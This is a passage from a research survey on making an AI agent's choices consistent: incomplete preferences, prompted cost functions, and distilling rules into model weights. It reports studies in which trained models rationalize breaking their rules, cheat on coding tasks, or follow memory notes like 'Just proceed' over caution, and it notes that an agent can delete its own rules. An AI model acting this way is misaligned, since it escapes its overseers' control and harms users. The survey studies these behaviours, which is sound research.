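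Thornley shows that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive, the agent knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backward from later choices to earlier ones. Suppose the agent turns down A and then has to choose between B and D. The policy could cause a conflict only if it ruled out B for being worse than A, and D was worse than B. By transitivity, D would then also be worse than A, so an agent that foresaw this choice would have kept A.

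Agents with circular preferences do not meet the first condition. If an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and has traded A for B, the policy forbids it from taking C, even though it prefers C to B. The policy therefore suits an agent with gaps in its ranking, but an agent with circular preferences still needs a priority list or a trade-off.

The second condition is also doubtful for an agent that works in separate sessions, because on Monday it usually cannot know which options it will have on Thursday. If the fast version stopped working on Wednesday, leaving only A− and something worse, every option would break the rule. The agent would need a fallback, such as choosing the best remaining option.

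Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops a more general version. At each step, the agent considers the plans it currently finds acceptable and avoids any that was worse than another of them at an earlier step. Petersen proves that an agent that follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when outcomes are uncertain. Because the rule only breaks ties, it never requires the agent to choose an option it likes less.

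One worry is that these tie-breaks will gradually fill in the agent's ranking. After giving up A, the agent has to treat B as better than A−, though it had no such preference before. Petersen shows that this process has a limit for agents that discover new options as they go. If the options fall into three groups and the agent can compare options only within a group, it will always have at least three options left to choose among arbitrarily.

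### Objections to the past-choices rule

Gustafsson doubts that past choices should matter at all. By Thursday the agent can no longer get A, so the loss of A is a sunk cost. If the agent has no preference between B and A−, choosing A− is not irrational. In Gustafsson's view, the mistake was giving up A on Monday.

That may be right about what rationality requires, but Thornley only needs to claim that a capable agent would have good reason to follow the policy, since doing so prevents a loss and sacrifices nothing the agent cares about. Avoiding Monday's trade would not be enough, because Gustafsson also describes a money pump with four choices that exploits agents with gaps in their preferences even when they are cautious about the first trade. That pump works only if the agents ignore what they have already turned down. *Choices without preferences* (2025) also questions the completeness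 axiom, and its analysis of choice with incomplete preferences is relevant to why people consider sunk costs and favor the status quo.

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, object that an agent with gaps in its preferences could do better by closing them. In their example, John and David share a pizza and change the topping only if both agree. From best to worst, John ranks the toppings pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy, and David ranks them anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom. If they can get from mushroom to pepperoni only by going through anchovy, they stay with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni, because John vetoes the change to anchovy and David would veto the change from anchovy to pepperoni.

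They could agree to give up some of their vetoes. Suppose that over many evenings this turns ten mushroom pizzas into anchovy and ten anchovy pizzas into pepperoni. They eat as much anchovy as before, but ten more pepperoni pizzas and ten fewer mushroom, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with similar gaps in its preferences has a reason to commit itself to a fuller ranking. For an agent with a memory file, that would mean writing a priority list.

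The argument for such an agreement has acknowledged weaknesses. It assumes that John and David ignore future trades when they use their vetoes but plan ahead when they make the agreement. It also requires them to have similar expectations about which trades will come up. An agent that follows Petersen's rule already chooses among whole plans, so such an agreement would help it less.

A commenter on Petersen's article also objects that once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete. This matters for Thornley's larger project, which uses preferential gaps to design agents that don't resist being shut down. It is much less of a problem for a coding agent that is only trying to choose consistently between versions of a program.

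### Costs written into the prompt

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested numerical trade-offs more directly. The researchers gave Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning) medical cases involving heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever or infant crying. In each case, the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers separately asked the model for the probability p that the patient had the condition.

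A cost function puts a number on each kind of mistake and on deferring:

- Expected cost of diagnosing = (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
- Expected cost of ruling out = p × cost of a missed case
- Expected cost of deferring = cost of deferring

Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed case has a loss of 4 and deferring has a loss of 0.5. If the probability of the condition is 0.3, diagnosing it has an expected loss of 0.7 and ruling it out has an expected loss of 1.2, so the model should defer. It should diagnose the condition when the probability is above 0.5 and rule it out when the probability is below 0.125.

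The researchers worked out which costs best explained each model's choices. They then wrote specific costs into the prompt and repeated the exercise. The implied costs usually moved toward the written ones, but many fell short or overshot, and some moved the wrong way. GPT-5's implied costs moved the wrong way in 12.5 percent of the comparisons at high reasoning and 25 percent at minimal reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's moved the wrong way most often, and Llama's were the most likely to overshoot.

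The table gives the share of decisions that matched a single cost function. In the first column, this is the function the model reported using. In each of the other columns, it is the function that best explained the model's choices under that column's prompt.

| Model | Costs the model reported | No written costs | Written costs | Written probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24–28% | 82% | 77% | 87–90% |
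| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 77% | 99–100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55–60% | 61% | 77% | 85–91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32–41% | 73% | 74% | 95–99% |

Written costs clearly helped only Llama, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning seems to have become less consistent. But this comparison is hard to interpret, because in some settings the models almost always deferred when they had no written costs. Suppose a model defers in 80 of 100 cases. A cost function that gives deferring a very low cost will match those 80 decisions without explaining the other 20. Now suppose that with written costs the model diagnoses, rules out and defers about equally often, and the best cost function matches 77 percent of its decisions. Always predicting the most common choice would match only about 33 percent, so the 77 percent match would be evidence of a much more consistent policy than the 80 percent match.

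A high score also doesn't show that a model obeyed the written costs, since the researchers fitted the function to its behavior. Another result suggests that the models followed fairly stable rules that differed from those in the prompt. Yamin and colleagues predicted how much each prompt should reduce the total cost of errors. The correlation between predicted and actual reductions was 0.56 when they assumed that the models had fully adopted the written costs, and 0.91 when they used the costs the models had apparently adopted.

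Writing the probability into the prompt produced the most consistent choices, whether it was the model's own earlier estimate or one calculated from the data. Part of this gain may come from the method, since the prompt then contained the number that the researchers used to score the decision. But the gain also suggests that some of the inconsistency comes from reassessing the facts each time. If so, an agent that saves "library C has one known flaw" may gain as much consistency as one that saves "security comes first." The models also deferred less often when the probability was written down, as if the penalty for deferring had increased.

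The models' reports of how bad each type of error was matched only 24 to 60 percent of their decisions. The models usually exaggerated how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm. These reports are the closest thing here to a rule an agent would write about itself. Like the mistaken note about reliability, they could change the agent's policy if later sessions followed them.

### Clearer rules and correct ones

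Scoring rubrics provide the closest test of whether models can clarify rules for themselves. Developers often have language models grade other models' answers against a written rubric, and the graders may disagree about what a line means. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, used such disagreements to find unclear lines, then had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them without using human ratings. Five models from three companies then graded news summaries, medical conversations and everyday dialogue.

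Han and Kim measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On the news summaries, rewriting the disputed lines raised agreement among the models from 0.58 to 0.65, while rewriting the same number of other lines had little effect. On the other two sets, agreement among the models did not improve enough to meet the standard Han and Kim had set in advance. Agreement with people did not detectably improve on any of the three sets.

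For an agent reading its own rule, one model's consistency over time matters more than agreement among five models. Han and Kim also had each model grade some of the material several times. On the news summaries, the clearer rubric made two small models from OpenAI and Google more consistent with themselves but made Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 less so. So a rule that helps different models agree may not make the model that reads it more consistent.

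A rule can also make choices consistent without making them good. "Choose the library whose name comes first in the alphabet" is unambiguous and would eliminate every cycle, but it ignores everything that makes a library good. An agent without a rule might pick an insecure library three times in ten. If that library came first alphabetically, the rule would make the agent pick it every time. The one advantage is that a repeated mistake is easier to notice and correct.

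In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) first check whether a model's grades stay stable when the prompt contains typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. They compare its grades with people's only if the model passes. The same order makes sense for an agent's rule. A user could first test whether the rule leads to the same answer under different wordings, and then whether that answer is good.

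None of these experiments had an agent write its own rule and then tested whether its choices became transitive. City populations would suit such a test because the right answers are known and some of the small models in Chawla and colleagues' study ranked cities inconsistently. Each model would see a sample of its own contradictory answers and write a rule, such as "Compare the population within the city limits, not the whole metropolitan area." In new sessions, it would compare other cities, with the questions worded in several ways, using its own rule, no rule, or an instruction to choose the city that comes first alphabetically. A model that followed the alphabetical rule would have no cycles but would be right only about half the time. If the models' own rules reduced cycles without improving accuracy, they would not have made the choices better.

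## Moving written commitments into the weights

A rule in a memory file works only if the harness loads it, and an agent with access to the file can delete the rule. Developers can avoid both problems by training the model to behave as if the rule were loaded even when it isn't. Luo and colleagues define agent memory as a store outside the model's frozen weights, so a rule trained into the weights would no longer count as memory.

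### Context distillation

The standard method, context distillation, starts with two copies of one model. The teacher has the rule in its context and the student does not. For the rule about deleting files, a developer would take four steps:

1. Collect many tasks in which an agent might delete something, plus some in which it would not.
2. Run the teacher on them with "Always ask before deleting files" in its context, and record its outputs or the probability it gives to each possible next token.
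3. Give the student the same tasks without the rule, and adjust its weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
4. Use the student as the agent from then on, without the rule.

In terms of the formula y = π(x, M), the developer wants new weights θ that make the student respond to the task x alone as the old model responded to x and M together. Training minimizes

L(θ) = D( π(· | x, M) ‖ π_θ(· | x) )

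averaged over the tasks. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero only when they are the same.

Suppose the agent can either ask or delete. Like model P in the earlier example, the teacher asks 95 percent of the time with the rule, and the student asks 20 percent of the time without it. The divergence is

0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.20) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.80) ≈ 1.34

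If training raises the student's rate to 85 percent, the divergence falls to 0.05. The rule raised the rate by 75 percentage points, and the student has gained 65, or 87 percent of that effect.

Training a model on a rule's text has a different effect from putting the rule in its context. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced context distillation and illustrated this difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its context will predict 64 next, while a model trained on the list won't predict 64 straight away but will pick up the pattern if someone starts counting. Likewise, training on the sentence "Always ask before deleting files" would mainly make a model more likely to write that sentence.

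Askell and colleagues distilled a 4,600-word prompt of 14 sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant into a model's weights, to keep the prompt's effect without filling the context. The distilled model did about as well as the prompted one on many of their tests. People who compared the two preferred the prompted model about 53 percent of the time, which is weak evidence that some of the effect was lost. The researchers also suggested distilling repeatedly, which they likened to giving the model a long-term memory or "pseudo-identity."

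*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) applied the method to task instructions. On ten language tasks, scored by overlap with reference answers, the model got 9.0 without instructions and 43.4 with them. After distillation it scored 34.7 without instructions, keeping about 75 percent of the gain.

### Correcting the student's own outputs

In these early versions the student trained off-policy, on text that the teacher had written or that came from a fixed collection. A teacher with the deletion rule in its context rarely starts typing a delete command before asking, so its outputs contain few examples of what to do after such a start. The student will sometimes start typing one without asking, and *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) explains that students do worse at such points because they have never trained on them. Even if the student has only a 2 percent chance per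 step of reaching a situation it hasn't trained on, it will do so at least once in 64 percent of 50-step sessions.

In on-policy training, the student writes the output and the teacher corrects it. Suppose the student, without the rule, has written "The build folder takes up 40 GB, so I'll" and assigns "remove" a 70 percent chance of coming next. Given the same words and the rule in its context, the teacher assigns "remove" 5 percent and "ask" 80 percent. Training makes "remove" less likely at that point and "ask" more likely. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) applies this to an agent's record of its own interactions, using the same model as both student and teacher.

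Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, write the objective as

L(θ) = average over t of D( π_θ(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π_teacher(· | M, x, y₍<t₎) )

Here the student generates the output y, and y₍<t₎ is the part before token t. They also reverse the order of the two distributions, which penalizes outputs that are likely under the student but unlikely under the teacher. The original order pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found that the original order worked better in practice, but they too got better results from the student's own outputs than from the teacher's.

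### How much of the effect survives

Ye and colleagues distilled two kinds of system prompt, one for answering medical questions and one for judging whether posts were abusive. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and task | No prompt | Prompt in context | Off-policy distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
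| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abuse | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, abuse | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, abuse | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

Every distilled model did better than the same model with the prompt in its context. By the calculation used above, the student in the first row would have kept 218 percent of the prompt's effect, so the students must have learned something besides the prompt, probably from practice on similar questions. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how faithfully a student follows the prompt, as it was for agents with lessons in their context.

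Another of their experiments is closer to self-written notes. Small models played two puzzle games with some of the rules withheld, and wrote lessons from their own attempts. In Sokoban, where the player pushes a box to a target, the model won 9.4 percent of games without lessons, 48.4 percent with the most useful set of lessons in context, and 53.9 percent after distillation. In Frozen Lake, with lessons chosen at random, the rates were 6.3, 20.2 and 26.5 percent. In one published lesson from Frozen Lake, the model called the holes in the ice "walls." That mistake is harmless because the player has to avoid the holes either way, but an agent could train this kind of error into itself.

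Shenfeld and colleagues provide a better test of retention because they used facts that could not have been in the model's original training data, taken from Wikipedia articles about disasters in 2025. With the right article in its context, Qwen2.5 7B answered 91 percent of questions with every detail correct. Without the article, it did so for 89 percent after on-policy distillation, 80 percent after ordinary training on questions and answers, and 9 percent after training on the articles' raw text. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98 percent after distillation and 80 percent after ordinary training. A model might therefore apply a rule distilled this way to cases the rule's wording does not cover, though applying a rule is different from recalling a fact.

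### What else changes

Training that adds one behavior can damage others. In one of Ye and colleagues' tests, a model that had learned the prompt about abusive posts answered medical questions. It scored about 4 points higher after on-policy training than after off-policy training, and about the same as it had before training. With Shenfeld and colleagues' method, a model trained on three skills in turn kept the earlier ones as it learned new ones, whereas ordinary fine-tuning made it lose them. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) likewise reports more forgetting when a student trains on the teacher's outputs.

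A later paper, *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), calls on-policy self-distillation a "powerful yet fragile training signal" and argues that it does not automatically prevent forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues also found some loss of earlier abilities, and their method needed about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a 3-billion-parameter model, which could not use its context well enough to be a useful teacher.

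Student models also pick up habits that make sense only for the teacher. In Shenfeld and colleagues' work, some students began answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text. A coding agent that had learned the deletion rule this way might say it was asking "because of my notes," although the notes no longer contained the rule.

Ye and colleagues normally froze the teacher during training. When they let it change along with the student, accuracy on Sokoban was 18.8 percent instead of 53.9 percent, and training sometimes collapsed. Omohundro's agent has a safeguard similar to the frozen teacher, since it judges each proposed change by its current utility function.

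### Models that write their own training data

An agent could also write its own training material. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model reads new information and writes a "self-edit" made up of training examples and sometimes settings such as the learning rate. The software then trains the model on its self-edit.

SEAL has two loops. The inner loop applies a self-edit and tests the updated model. The outer loop compares several candidate self-edits and trains the model to write more like the ones that worked. Given a passage of text, the model typically writes a self-edit that lists facts that follow from the passage. For the deletion rule, the self-edit might contain "If the user asks for more disk space, ask before removing anything" and many similar lines.

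Zweiger and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B on questions about passages it could no longer see.

| Training material | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, before the outer loop | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, after the outer loop | 47.0% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, which again suggests that an agent would gain little from training only on the text of its rule. After two rounds of the outer loop, the small model's own notes helped it about as much as notes from GPT-4.1, a much more capable model. In a second experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters chose how to train itself on visual puzzles. Its self-edits led to correct solutions 72.5 percent of the time, up from 20 percent before the outer loop. The test used only eight puzzles,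 which the researchers had chosen because they were solvable with the right training.

When the researchers applied one self-edit after another, the model gradually got worse at questions about the earlier passages. A commitment about deleting files that an agent trained into itself could therefore weaken even if the agent later trained only on unrelated things. Adding a line to a memory file, by contrast, leaves the wording of the earlier lines unchanged.

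### Training on written principles

Developers already train models on long documents that specify how the models should behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models first on synthetic documents discussing such a specification, and then on examples of good behavior. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values if their specifications differed. A written principle can thus influence how a model generalizes from examples that fit more than one principle.

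Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested how well such principles last. They wrote a constitution with five rules for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The rules were to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favor America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. Training had three stages:

1. The model trained on documents that described the rules in various settings.
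2. It answered questions with the constitution in its context. The researchers kept the answers and reasoning that fitted the constitution, and trained the model to produce them without it.
3. It practiced on further questions, and a judge model rewarded answers that followed the constitution.

Afterward the model almost always chose the listed cheeses, which it had rarely done before. The cheese rule is a local rule, like "stay with library C." Chen found that compaction harms such rules the most, so training could help them the most.

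The researchers then rewarded the model for breaking a rule by answering harmful requests, which they had rewritten as math problems. After 60 steps of this training, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82 percent of such requests, up from 8 percent. The models with a constitution were at 60 percent after the same number of steps and had nearly caught up after 120. When some of the training continued to reward the constitution, the rate still reached 65 percent. A model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm changed about as slowly, so the rule itself did not cause the delay.

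The models also learned to argue in their reasoning that their rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon." They did this before 92 percent of their harmful answers, compared with 34 percent for the original model after the same training. Putting the constitution back in the context did not restore the refusals.

Some of the training did last. After training that rewarded cheating on coding tasks, the models with a constitution cheated more on similar tasks but still cheated less than the original model on short written ones. Giving reasons for the rules made little difference, although Li and colleagues had found that reasons made models less likely to reinterpret their rules. Khursheed and colleagues also cite mixed results from other researchers. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues found that the effects of training on constitutional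 documents persisted through later harmlessness training, but another group found that a small share of conflicting examples could erase such effects.

These attempts to train against a rule were deliberate, so they don't show how fast a rule would fade in ordinary use. They do show that a rule in the weights is still vulnerable to further training, even though the agent can't change it with its editing tools.

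### What the agent gains and loses

Once a rule is in the weights, it applies in every session, even when the harness loads no files. Compaction cannot drop it, and an agent that can edit only text cannot delete it. Training also changes the agent's inclinations, so the rule no longer has to overcome an opposing one each time. In the example above, the agent used to ask 20 percent of the time and now asks 85 percent of the time by default.

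Training a rule into the weights removes the easiest way to revoke it, but the agent can still write a note that contradicts the rule, which may work nearly as well. In *The Memory Trap*, notes such as "Just proceed" overrode Claude Sonnet 4.6's usual caution, even though that caution came partly from training.

A trained rule also belongs to one set of weights, so unlike a memory file, it does not carry over when the user switches to a newer model. The developer would have to keep the original text and train the new model on it.

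Checking a trained rule is much harder than reading a line in a file. The only general method is to test the agent, and even a perfect record leaves some doubt. If the agent follows the rule in all 100 test sessions, its true failure rate could still be 3 percent, since an agent with that rate has about a 5 percent chance of passing every session. Ruling out a 1 percent failure rate with the same confidence would take about 300 sessions without a failure.

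Tests may also miss what the model has learned to respond to. Snell and colleagues trained a model to perform one of four tasks when it saw that task's number, then shuffled the numbers and trained it again. When each number appeared only with texts from its own task, the model was right 68 percent of the time. But it also did the task that matched the text 61 percent of the time when it saw the wrong number, because it was going by the kind of text. Mixing the texts across numbers during training reduced this to 16 percent. An agent that learned the deletion rule only from build folders might similarly have learned to ask about build folders.

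Distillation copies what the teacher did with the rule, including its mistakes. In McMillan's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the required comment in only 68 percent of functions, and a student that matched it perfectly would do the same. If the teacher reads a rule too broadly, or has a note that is too broad, as most of those in *The Memory Trap* were, the student will learn to apply the rule too broadly as well. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) points out that pure self-distillation has no outside check on results, so it cannot favor a correct output over one that merely looks plausible. Developers can add a check by discarding outputs that break the rule, as Khursheed and colleagues did before their second stage of training.

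A developer who has kept a copy of the old weights can easily reverse the training, but restoring the copy also undoes everything the model has learned since. Removing only the rule requires more training, which has its own side effects. Snell and colleagues' experiment with shuffled numbers shows that later training can overwrite an earlier association, at least when the new examples are varied enough. The developer can also put each change in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be detached. SEAL used adapters because they take little compute to train. An adapter for the deletion rule would be almost as easy to remove as a line in a file, but no easier to read than the model's other weights.

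### Training a model to agree with itself

To make its choices consistent, an agent could train on its own judgments instead of writing a rule. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tried something like this with a small version of Google's Gemma 4. They took 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to confirm that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical position, such as utilitarianism. It then compared the arguments in pairs, in both orders, and was rewarded for writing the ones it judged best. If its preference changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie.

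The researchers then gave the model new moral problems from other sources.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed when the options switched places, on ambiguous cases | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Replies that accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Conflicts in which the model sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Correct morals chosen for fables | 56.5% | 53.4% |

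The model became much more consistent when the options changed places, but by these measures its moral judgment did not improve, and it did slightly worse on the fables. According to a larger model's scores of the same replies, the trained model also accepted the user's framing more often. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching firm verdicts starts from whatever the user has said because that is easiest. A coding agent trained this way might stop favoring the library that the user mentions first, but more readily accept the user's claim that it is the safe choice.

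The gain in consistency was also narrow. When the trained model judged other people's arguments, its preference changed with the order in 38.5 percent of pairs, up from 29.9 percent. Omohundro expected a self-improving agent to find and remove its inconsistencies, but this one reduced one kind and increased another. The study covers one small model, and the researchers ran each version of the training only once.

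Text in the context did better than training on the main measure. With four well-chosen examples in its context and no training, the original model changed its verdict in only 2.1 percent of the ambiguous cases and sided with the storyteller much less often. But it accepted the user's framing in 29 percent of replies. Both methods made the model's verdicts more stable, but neither made it more independent of the user.

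Self-training seems more promising when it targets a particular inconsistency and the model already answers well under some conditions. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) studies models that grade an answer against a list of criteria and whose verdict on one criterion depends on the others listed. A teacher that saw one criterion at a time corrected a student that graded against the whole list. With Qwen3 8B, the share of scientific answers whose verdicts all matched those given one criterion at a time rose from 22 to 59 percent. On medical conversations, the share for the larger Qwen3 32B stayed at 36 percent.

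A developer could adapt this to the choice between libraries by giving the teacher a plain table of facts, giving the student the same facts in a user's words, and having the teacher correct the student. The student would learn to match the teacher's choices, so its own choices would be only as good as those.

### Who decides on the training

In all of these experiments, people chose the training method and the measure of success, even when a model wrote the text. Shenfeld and colleagues describe today's AI systems as static after deployment because they can look things up and follow prompts but do not update their own weights. Zweiger and colleagues imagine agents that write a self-edit after an interaction to trigger a weight update, but in SEAL the researchers' software started every update. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could be any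 program, but SEAL and the paper's own system let the model choose only the training data and settings for a fixed procedure.

An agent with a command line, an open-weight model and enough computing power could start a training run much as it starts any other program. An agent that runs on a company's hosted model can at most ask for one, and the developer decides.

Models have some part in writing the principles. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, describes the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for its models and plays a crucial role in their training. Its list of authors includes several Claude models. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) also uses a constitution that its researchers wrote with AI agents. But contributing to such a document differs from committing oneself, because people decide whether to use it, and the model trained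 on it may be a successor to the one that helped write it.

By the test used earlier for locks, a trained rule is a self-commitment only if the agent asked for the training, could have declined it, and would not have received it otherwise. A coding agent could meet this test by proposing its deletion rule for training. The developer would have good reason to hesitate, because many customers' agents usually share the same weights. Training in "Stay with library C" because it suits one project would push every other customer toward library C as well. To avoid this, the developer would need a separate adapter for that agent, and someone would have to track what it contained.
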